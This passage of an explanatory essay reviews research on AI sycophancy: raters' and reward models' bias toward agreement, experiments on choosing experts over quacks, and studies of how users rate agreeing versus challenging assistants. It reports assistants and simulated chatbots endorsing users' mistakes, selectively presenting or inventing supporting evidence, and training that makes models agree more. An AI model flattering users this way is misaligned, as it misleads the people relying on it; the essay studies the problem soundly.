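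The reward model's bias toward agreement comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds that they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, taken over all pairs of such answers. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the votes correctly, agreeing answers have the higher average score exactly when this number is positive.

A simple majority for agreement is not enough. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine pairings out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so convincing that it wins 99%. Agreement then wins 54% of all votes, yet the average log-odds are

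0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09

Corrections score higher on average, and gentle training makes the assistant agree less. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh a widespread but mild preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average for most prompts, but the agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30–40%. That share was slightly higher for the challenges.

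These scores predicted how selection would change the model's agreement with users. The researchers sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. After full reinforcement learning, the model agreed more often than before across all prompts. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but the researchers did not separate questions the model could answer from those it could not, so the results do not show how much of the agreement came from ignorance.

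Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like an answer that supports the user even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief themselves. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this conjecture. The game gives another reason to expect the same pattern, because a user who has stated her view and then votes may have no private evidence left with which to recognise a quack.

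## Can people tell an informed adviser from one who agrees with them?

The chooser in Hörner and Onuchic's benchmark picks the expert 79.2% of the time because she knows how both advisers behave and draws the right conclusions from it. In experiments with a similar choice, most people picked the quack.

### Paying people to find the expert

Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, in *The Expert and the Charlatan* (2020), gave 272 students in York and Southampton eleven multiple-choice questions on economic policy. They treated an answer as correct if at least 70% of the academic economists they consulted had chosen it. Two computerised advisers answered the same questions. One, the expert, gave the correct answer 85% of the time and a random one otherwise (31 participants had an expert with 70% accuracy). The other, which the researchers call the Charlatan, always gave the most popular answer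 among 73 laypeople in Greece, which was right on six of the eleven questions.

1. Participants answered each question themselves and then saw what the two advisers said, without knowing which was which.
2. They looked over all the answers and picked one adviser to answer the whole questionnaire for them.
3. They went through the questions again, learned the correct answer after each one, and could switch advisers at any point.

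In the second step, each correct answer by the chosen adviser earned the participant 80p. The expert was therefore worth about £7.50 on average and the quack £4.80. (Seventy participants played for points only.)

A first group of 69 students knew how accurate the two advisers were but not how they arrived at their answers, and only 15% chose the expert. Another 203 also knew that the less accurate adviser always gave the most popular answer, and 28% of them chose the expert. The difference between the groups could be due to chance. Most of these students chose the less accurate adviser, even though it had no access to any participant's own answers and relied on a poll of 73 Greeks.

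The first group's choice was reasonable given what they knew. Its members answered 47% of the questions correctly on average. If the quack's mistakes had been unrelated to theirs, they would have agreed with the expert on about 43% of questions and with the quack on about 34%. Agreement would then have been a sign of accuracy, as it is for the newspaper reader in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory.

The second group had the information to see through this. On average, 63% of the Greek laypeople had chosen the most popular answer, so a typical participant should have expected to agree with the quack on about 63% of questions. If she answers a share p of the questions correctly, she agrees with the expert on a share of

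0.85p + 0.05(1 − p)

This is larger than 0.63 only if p is above 0.725, or at least eight correct answers out of eleven. (Alysandratos and colleagues put the cut-off at seven, but their formula gives eight.) Anyone who thinks she did worse than that should pick the adviser she disagrees with more. Ninety-nine participants believed they had at most six correct answers and shared more answers with the quack than with the expert. Only 23 of them chose the expert.

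Feedback helped slowly, and by the last question 46% of the first group and 52% of the second were choosing the expert. According to the researchers' models of rational learning, three to five questions with feedback should have been enough for the average participant, and 70–75% should have been choosing the expert by the end. The predicted share is below 100% because the expert's mistakes were random, and in some sessions the quack did at least as well. Without those sessions, the prediction rises to 90–100%, while the actual share was about 60%.

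A simpler rule described the choices better. Participants seemed to count each adviser's correct answers but give extra credit to the adviser they had picked first. This rule matched about 84% of choices, compared with 51% and 56% for the two rational models, but part of its advantage came from the researchers fitting the amount of extra credit separately for each participant.

In Meloso and colleagues' laboratory test of reputational cheap talk, the evaluators also learned the right answer and still judged badly, because they did not allow for how often reporters lied. Nunnari, one of the researchers, recommends in Bocconi University's *why pundits can be unreliable* that evaluators judge an adviser by how accurate he turns out to be, not by what he advises. The students in York and Southampton could do that in the third step, but about half still ended up with the less accurate adviser.

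### When logic alone identifies the expert

*'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023) made the task easier. It recruited 600 people, representative of England and Wales in age and sex, and gave them ten questions with two options each. The expert was now always right. The quack, now called the Populist, again gave the most popular answer, which was right on only four questions. The participants knew all this, and picking the expert paid £3.15 instead of £1.05.

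The participants fell into three groups of 200. The first saw their own answers beside the advisers' answers. The second also learned how many questions they had answered correctly. The third saw another person's answers and that person's score.

Participants in the second and third groups can usually identify the expert from their own scores. Suppose a participant learns that she had five correct answers, and sees that one adviser agreed with her five times and the other seven times. An adviser who is always right agrees with her exactly as often as she is right, so the first adviser is the expert. This method requires no knowledge of economics and fails only if both advisers agreed with her equally often.

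| What participants saw | Chose the expert | Chose the adviser with more matching answers (ties excluded) | Chose the expert when the quack had more matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 32.5% | 84.9% | 17.2% |
| Their own answers and score | 42% | 62.6% | 38.9% |
| Another person's answers and score | 34% | 68% | 33.3% |

Misplaced confidence explains most of the failure in the first group. On one question, two thirds of all 600 participants gave the wrong answer and were at least 70% sure of it. The researchers calculated whom each person in the first group should have chosen if their stated confidence had been justified. By this calculation, people in that group should have chosen the expert only 28.5% of the time, slightly less often than they did, so better reasoning from the same beliefs would not have helped them.

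When the two advisers' numbers of matching answers differed, everyone in the second group could have identified the expert, but only 45.6% did.

People may also choose a source that agrees with them because they like it, a preference that Michael Thaler and other economists have studied. The third group was meant to test for something similar. Its members compared the advisers with a stranger's answers, so they had no pride at stake. They did little better than the first group overall, but their task was harder, because the quack had more matching answers than the expert for 153 of them, compared with 122 in the first group and 113 in the second. In those cases, they found the expert nearly as often as the second group did. Pride therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since many people pick the adviser whose answers match even when the answers are somebody else's.

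Choosing an adviser by agreement works well for people who know the subject. Among participants with at least eight correct answers, 80–100% picked the expert. Hörner and Onuchic's chooser never finds the truth implausible, but the average participant here got little more than half of the answers right and often felt sure of the wrong ones. Popular answers in economics are also often wrong. Where popular opinion is more reliable, choosing a quack who repeats it would do less harm, though he would still know nothing.

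If a company trained an assistant on choices like these, the assistant would gain more approval by repeating common mistakes than by correcting them, even if it knew nothing about the individual user.

Telling people who the expert is might not solve the problem. In *I know best*, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva asked a representative sample to predict unemployment and inflation, then asked whether they would change their predictions if most experts had predicted the opposite. Very few said they would. Some of that reluctance may be justified, because experts often get such forecasts wrong, but participants were no more willing to follow a large majority of their peers.

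### Evidence chosen to fit the user's guess

An assistant can also mislead by choosing which evidence to show. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a user who is weighing several hypotheses. She tells an assistant one of them, picked at random with the probability she assigns to it. An unbiased assistant ignores her guess and passes on evidence as the world produces it. With enough of that evidence, she will find the truth if it is among her hypotheses. A sycophantic assistant gives her the kind of evidence she would expect if her guess were right. She does not know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the evidence had come from the world.

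Write p(h) for her belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d) for the chance that the sycophantic assistant shows her evidence d, averaged over the guesses she might state. Her average belief in h after seeing the evidence is

Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

where the sum runs over all the evidence she might see. The two p(d) terms cancel because her guesses follow her own beliefs. On average she ends up believing exactly what she believed before, and the truth does not appear anywhere in the calculation.

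Suppose she is 70% sure of A over B, and a typical piece of evidence favours the right answer 60% of the time. A piece of evidence for A raises her confidence in A to 78%, and a piece for B lowers it to 61%. The sycophantic assistant shows her evidence for A 54% of the time, which keeps the average at 70%. But if she keeps stating guesses in line with her current beliefs, her own confidence will drift toward certainty of A or B over a long conversation. Out of a hundred such users, about seventy will become sure of A and thirty sure of B, whichever is right. With an unbiased assistant, all hundred would eventually settle on the right answer.

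Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the example suggests narrower rules such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants told their guess, and how sure they were of it, to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which then gave them a new sequence.

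The researchers gave the assistant different instructions for different groups. If a participant guessed "increases by 2", an assistant instructed to confirm guesses might offer 8, 10, 12, and one instructed to contradict them might offer 2, 8, 14. Both sequences fit the true rule. A third assistant took sequences of even numbers from a random list, and a fourth ran the game without instructions on how to choose sequences.

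| How the assistant chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Of the participants who used a fifth assistant, which was instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, 11.8% found the rule. The assistant without instructions produced about the same results as the one instructed to confirm guesses, so people can get agreement without asking for it.

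Participants found the rule about twice as often with random sequences as with sequences chosen to contradict their guesses. The difference between the contradicting and confirming assistants was small enough to be due to chance. This may be because 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increases in equal steps", so refuting one narrow guess can lead to another. An assistant that always disagrees is also responding to the user's opinion, while the random sequences, which helped most, didn't depend on it.

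About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the assistant confirmed, and this difference in dropout may have affected the comparison. The puzzle is also abstract, with little at stake. And the assistant that confirmed guesses needed the rule to follow its instructions, so it is more like an informed adviser who withholds useful evidence than like an uninformed adviser.

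### Can a user who expects flattery discount it?

Batista and Griffiths assume that the user has no idea the assistant is fitting evidence to her guess. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, also simulate a user who has been warned. Their user talks to a chatbot about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. Each conversation has 100 rounds:

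1. She states an opinion, choosing each side as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth 60% of the time.
3. It reports one piece. In an impartial round, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. In a sycophantic round, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
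4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy, from a chatbot that never flatters to one that always does. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

A naive user believes that every round is impartial. If the chatbot always flatters her, she becomes convinced of the false answer in half of the conversations, depending mostly on which opinion she happens to state first. Even a chatbot that flatters her in one round in ten misleads her significantly more often than an impartial one.

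Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the chatbot can still choose the more agreeable of two true facts. If the user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A chatbot that always picks the agreeable fact can do so whenever at least one of the two supports her, which happens 64% of the time:

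1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

If she states the true opinion, the figure is 84%. Early on, these selected facts still favour the truth overall. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, she states it so often that most of the facts she receives support it, and she tends to become even more sure of it.

The informed user knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies in both kinds of round. She does not know how often it flatters her, so she estimates this during the conversation while also trying to answer the original question. The chatbot misleads her much less often than it misleads the naive user. When it flatters her most of the time, she notices that its replies follow her opinions and stops relying on them. But in the simulations, a chatbot that flattered her in 10–50% of rounds misled her significantly more often than an impartial one did.

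A chatbot restricted to true facts misled the informed user more often than one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them. On the figures above, if the user keeps stating the false opinion, a chatbot that always picks the agreeable fact supports her 64% of the time, close to the 60% she would get from an impartial chatbot if that opinion were true. She would need a long conversation to tell these two situations apart, unless she also stated the opposite opinion and saw how the replies changed. She does this less often as she becomes more certain.

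The risk to this ideal user is still small. She starts with even odds and considers every level of sycophancy equally likely. If the chatbots she meets do vary that way, Bayes' rule limits her average chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer to 1 in 99, though her chance may be higher with a particular chatbot. Chandra and colleagues are right that small rates matter when a billion people use chatbots, but their results suggest that an accurate warning would remove most of the danger for someone who could make full use of it.

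Real users may not be able to tell the difference. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who developed false beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. Both came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but carried on. Two cases prove little, but in the experiments on economic advice, most participants knew how the quack chose its answers and still picked it.

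## Do users penalise an assistant that challenges them?

In Hörner and Onuchic's benchmark, an honest expert does better when the truth is unexpected. Whether real users reward an assistant for contradicting them depends partly on what counts as approval. Researchers have measured approval by asking people to rate an assistant after a chat, to choose between assistants they have tried, or to say whether they would come back.

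These measures can give different results. Someone might give a blunt assistant a low rating but return to it because its advice worked. Or she might rate two assistants equally but always pick the same one when she has to choose. Companies can collect ratings with thumbs-up buttons, choices with side-by-side votes, and return rates from usage figures. The game includes only choices.

### Ratings after a chat

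Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the language model GPT-5.4-mini four personas. They told the "objective" persona to judge claims on their merits, point out bad reasoning and hold its position unless the user gave it a reason to change. The soft-sycophantic persona had to affirm the user first and raise any concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona was told never to say the user was wrong. The baseline received no such instructions.

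The instructions hardly changed the model's accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, where all four personas answered 53–54% of the questions correctly. The personas differed when a user kept pressing for another answer. In a test built on questions that invite common misconceptions, the objective persona ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one.

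Naveed and Fain then assigned each of 200 people to one persona. Every participant discussed three proposals with it: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The objective persona scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust.

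Participants were clearly less satisfied with the objective persona than with the baseline, but its average of 3.76, against the baseline's 4.41, was still close to "agree" on the statement that they were satisfied. The two sycophantic personas gained nothing over the baseline. For example, the hard-sycophantic one scored 0.03 points higher on respect and 0.12 lower on satisfaction, differences that could easily be due to chance.

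The accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks. The objective persona resisted pressure on factual questions, but the people who rated it discussed policies on which reasonable people differ. They never saw it stick to a correct answer, so they cannot have marked it down for that. They disliked something about how it discussed their opinions.

One possible reason is that the objective persona left some participants less sure of their opinions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% of those with the baseline. Losing confidence may be an improvement even if it is unpleasant, but on these topics there is no way to tell.

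In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. Those who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words per email, compared with 9 for the baseline. Another language model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly. People therefore did more work with the challenging assistant for no measurable gain, which would give them little reason to like it better. However, Naveed and Fain report ratings only for the policy discussions.

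### Choices between assistants

A person's rating of one assistant doesn't show whether they would choose it over an alternative. In the last of five studies in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people a choice of three assistants, labelled only A, B and C. Each participant described a personal situation and had a short chat about it with each assistant. One affirmed the participant's views and reasoning, a neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one questioned the participant's views and argued against them. Participants then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

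Most participants (54.6%) chose the affirming assistant. The test statistic in the paper implies that 25.0% chose one of the other two assistants and 20.4% chose the other, but it doesn't show which share belongs to which. At least a fifth of participants therefore preferred the assistant that argued with them. The two shares differ by 23 people out of the 227 who chose either assistant, which is small enough to be chance.

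This matters for what "penalise" means. Compared with an assistant that affirmed them, people turned away from the one that challenged them. But they turned away from the neutral one to about the same extent. The missing affirmation seems to have cost the challenging assistant more than the challenge did. (These are first choices only, so the majority may still have disliked one of the other two more.)

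The reasons people gave support the same conclusion. Those who chose the affirming assistant were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it was the easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. All three groups were about equally likely to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

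In an earlier study in the same paper, 391 people rated either the affirming or the neutral assistant on the support it gave. The affirming one scored higher on understanding, on recognition of their strengths and on how certain it made them feel, but not significantly higher on practical advice or new perspectives. These users apparently did not mistake agreement for knowledge, and wanted something other than knowledge from the conversation.

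The students whom Alysandratos and colleagues paid to find the expert, however, wanted the better-informed adviser but failed to recognise him. An honest assistant can therefore lose either because users don't want the better-informed adviser or because they can't tell which one it is. Better judgement would fix only the second problem.

A preference of this size would affect training. If the Bradley-Terry formula extends to choices among three options, a reward model trained on these choices would score the affirming style 0.8 to 1.0 points higher than either of the other two. With a training strength of β = 1, an assistant that affirmed its users half the time would end up affirming them about 69–73% of the time.

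### Willingness to return

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured ratings and intentions to return in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed what the participant had done about as often as leading commercial systems do, while the other did not. The remaining 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. They didn't know that Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong.

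Participants rated the agreeing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats and in one of the two experiments with imagined disputes, they also trusted the agreeing assistant 6–9% more and rated their likelihood of returning with a similar question 13% higher. In the live chats, likelihood of returning differed by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

Users approved more of the agreeing assistant, though its effects look worse. After the live chats, people who had talked to it felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

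The experiments compared agreement with disapproval. They had no neutral version because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read neutral replies as quiet approval. The 13% therefore combines any reward for agreeing with any penalty for disapproving. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral assistant, and their result suggests that the reward for agreeing could be the larger part.

Intending to use an assistant again is also different from doing so. The closest evidence on actual return comes from another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were to have twelve conversations with it over three weeks, about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The affirming assistant was consistently rated as more understanding and more helpful than the other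 two, but people did not stop using the challenging one significantly more often. Across the three assistants, 84.3% of participants completed all twelve conversations.

Participants earned a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence about users who can leave at any time. But it shows that a consistent difference in ratings need not lead to a difference in use when people have another reason to continue, which outside an experiment would have to be the quality of the advice.

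### More agreement than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested what happens when an assistant agrees even more than ordinary ones do, which the evidence above does not show. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with a version instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

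Even the ordinary chatbot mostly raised considerations that favoured the participant's leaning (62% on average, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version). In one conversation, a participant was inclined to sign up for many tedious counting jobs. The ordinary chatbot said that this could increase the participant's earnings, then warned that repetitive work tends to feel longer than people expect.

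Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate how useful and how enjoyable each chat had been, and to choose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, so the choices had a small real consequence. Participants chose without having tried the alternative side by side.

Extra sycophancy slightly reduced how useful and enjoyable participants found the chatbot and how often they wanted to keep it, but the effects were tiny. On five-point scales, usefulness fell by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03. Participants wanted to keep the chatbot they had just used about 65% of the time, and the more sycophantic instructions reduced that by 1.5 percentage points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Replacing the older GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised it by more than five percentage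 points, so users cared more about which model they had than about the extra sycophancy.

The chats also changed what people decided. Without a chat, participants who leaned toward a higher answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned toward a lower one. The ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth, even though most of what it said supported people's initial leaning. The more sycophantic version left the gap roughly unchanged.

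Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 of them, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The likely explanation is that opposing points, though in the minority, carried more weight because people had neglected them. On tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the ordinary version, which suggests that this version did not merely pull everybody toward the middle.

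So the chatbot that moved people further from their first inclination was also the one they liked slightly better. This is the best evidence in these studies that users don't penalise disagreement in general. But both versions agreed with the user more than they disagreed, and no version was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, so the result shows only that users accepted some disagreement from a mostly agreeable assistant.

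### Does approval level off?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want. If so, approval rises with agreement up to the level of current models, then flattens or dips. The table lists the relevant comparisons.

| Study | Comparison | Kind of approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Objective persona against the baseline | Rating | 0.5–0.8 points lower out of 5 |
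| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement at the usual commercial rate against disapproval | Rating and intention to return | Quality 9–15% higher, return 13% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirming assistant against neutral and challenging ones | Choice | 54.6% chose the affirming one |
| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic personas against the baseline | Rating | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra sycophancy against an ordinary chatbot | Rating and choice to keep the chatbot | Slightly lower on all three measures |

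The first three rows cover assistants that agree less than ordinary ones, and in each case the more agreeable assistant did better with users. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant is in this group because GPT-4o tends to affirm users by default, and the researchers had to remove the affirmation from its replies in a second step. The last two rows cover assistants that agree more than ordinary ones, and there the more agreeable assistant had no advantage.

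Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their ordinary chatbot was typical by sending the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. About two thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version.

The pattern fits the reading, but the evidence that approval stops rising is weaker than the evidence that it rises at first. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per persona, too few to detect a small gain. Their baseline also averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, which left little room for improvement. Conlon and Schwardmann's study, with about 10,000 chats and average ratings near 3.5, has neither problem and is the main reason to believe that approval stops rising.

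However, its decisions were mostly impersonal. In the studies of personal conflicts and dilemmas, nobody compared an ordinary assistant with a more agreeable one, so approval there might keep rising as the assistant becomes more agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects when a person's identity or self-regard is at stake.

If approval peaks near current models' level of agreement, a small reduction in agreement should lower approval only slightly, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak. Suppose the baseline sits at the peak and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it. Naveed and Fain's objective persona scored 0.64 points lower on satisfaction than the baseline, so a persona halfway between the two would score only 0.16 points lower. None of the four studies tested such an assistant, although it is the kind a cautious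 company would be most likely to build.

### Disagreement or tone

The objective persona was more willing to disagree than the others, but it was also told to skip unnecessary praise, keep its answers short and point out flaws even when the user hadn't asked. The sycophantic personas were told to be warm. Naveed and Fain note that they cannot say whether users objected to the disagreement or to the persona's manner.

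Cheng and colleagues varied agreement and style separately in an experiment with 804 people. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Participants rated the critical replies lower on quality and trust, and were less willing to return to the assistant after reading them. Style had no significant effect of its own on any of these measures.

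The style did matter in one combination. Agreement raised people's belief in the assistant's integrity less when the reply was warm than when it was machine-like. An experiment by Sun and Wang had a similar result. According to the summary in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), agreement reduced trust when the assistant was also very friendly, because users found the combination inauthentic.

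Warmth is different from tact, though, because a warm reply can still tell someone bluntly that they behaved badly, and a machine-like reply can say so carefully. None of these experiments compared tactful and blunt versions of the same correction. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot comes closest to showing that tact helps, since it phrased its objections agreeably and users did not mark it down, but it also objected less often than a challenging assistant would.

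The subject of the disagreement may be as important. The experiments that found the clearest preference for agreement concern personal conflicts and dilemmas, where disagreeing with someone can mean judging her conduct, such as telling her that she treated a friend unfairly. They therefore provide little evidence about how people react when an expert corrects a fact, such as the date a house was built.

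### Nobody told the users who was right

In the theory of media slant, readers stop rewarding agreement once they learn what happened. None of the four studies tested whether users of assistants do the same. The policy discussions had no right answer. In the personal disputes, the Reddit users' verdict was the benchmark, but participants did not see it. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had a correct answer, but participants rated each chatbot right after deciding, without first seeing the correct answer.

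Without that information, users have to judge by how the conversation felt. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, who each saw only one assistant, often described the agreeing one as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In another experiment, where people tried three assistants, those who preferred the challenging one most often described their choice as objective. Seeing an alternative may help users recognise when an assistant is merely agreeing with them, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

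Participants found Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, even though it made them surer of their decisions. They may have noticed that it told them little they hadn't already thought of.

Some people run their own tests on ChatGPT in everyday use. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum on ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. One user proposed deliberately weak business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, and it supported them all. Others compared its answers with rival chatbots' answers, or noticed that it reversed itself when they reframed a question. These are sensible tests for an uninformed adviser that echoes the user's stated view.

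The researchers found these discussions by searching for words related to flattery and agreement, so the discussions cannot show how many users test their assistants. Some people who were isolated or coping with trauma recognised the behaviour but wanted the affirmation, and said it helped them.

Even if users got feedback, the penalty might fade only slowly, since the students choosing between an expert and a quack were slow to learn from feedback.

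### When an honest assistant keeps its approval

Where assistants resisted their users' views and kept their approval, the user had a practical decision to make and the assistant had something to add. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people sought this kind of help. When participants could say whether they wanted a chat about the present task or a later one, they asked to discuss the present task more often if it was complex or had a correct answer, and less often if it was a moral one. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less, so experience does not seem to teach people to ignore objections.

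An honest assistant also avoids much of the penalty by agreeing when the user is right. The challenging assistants in these experiments questioned people whether or not there was anything to correct. Suppose each disagreement lowers an assistant's satisfaction rating by 0.6 points, roughly the drop for the objective persona, and its users are wrong on three questions out of ten. If it disagrees only when they are wrong, its average rating falls by 0.18 points.

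How much this helps depends on the kind of approval. A user deciding which assistant to keep can weigh the occasional unwelcome correction against everything else the assistant has done for her, including corrections that proved useful. A thumbs-down or a lost side-by-side vote applies to only one answer. If an assistant is trained on such votes, the full 0.6 points would count against the very answers in which the user was wrong and the assistant said so.

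## Do assistants agree out of ignorance or against what they know?

In the model of Hörner and Onuchic, only the adviser without the answer panders. An AI assistant can agree with a mistaken user when it has no better answer (ignorant agreement) or when it has one but gives the user's anyway (knowing agreement). If a house dates from 1840 and the assistant confirms its owner's date of 1870, the agreement could be of either kind.

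To tell which kind of agreement this is, a researcher can ask the assistant for the date many times, in fresh conversations where nobody has mentioned 1870. If it gives the correct date, 1840, every time, it knows the answer, and it goes against what it knows when it confirms 1870. If its dates range from 1810 to 1890, it was guessing. A single correct answer proves little because it may be a lucky guess, and an assistant can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) similarly defines sycophancy in the strict sense as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false, and keeps only facts that a model judges correctly.

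In almost all the experiments below, the assistant is told what the user thinks. In the game, the expert is sure to be honest only if the chooser keeps her own evidence private. So if assistants in these experiments agreed with claims they knew were false, that wouldn't refute the theorem, but it would show that users who state their views can't rely on the theorem to guarantee honest advice.

### Does approval teach agreement?

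In an early and influential study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause of sycophancy in raters' choices. They took about 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected for preference training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

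The researchers then used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to test what happens when a company optimises for such choices. As they had it pick from more candidate answers, up to 32, the chosen answers gave in to users' wrong suggestions less often. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback toward what users liked and repeated their mistakes. Some of this behaviour was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed.

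In another test, using 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the endorsements, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

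In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied the same question with three datasets, including the one from Anthropic. In that dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries.

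Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves. On disputed factual claims, though, the gap was slightly larger in Anthropic's data than in Chatbot Arena.

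Even raters who care only about the truth can teach an ignorant assistant to agree. Suppose 70% of users' claims are right and raters always prefer the correct verdict. An assistant that cannot tell true claims from false ones will win 70% of comparisons by agreeing and 30% by disagreeing, so training pushes it toward always agreeing. An assistant that can tell them apart wins every time by agreeing only when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern, that data full of valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

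Companies also use language models as raters, and these models can reward agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on an AI judge's scores. They selected values that seemed likely to make the judge reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when the instructions suppressed them. Values chosen at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

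### The GPT-4o update

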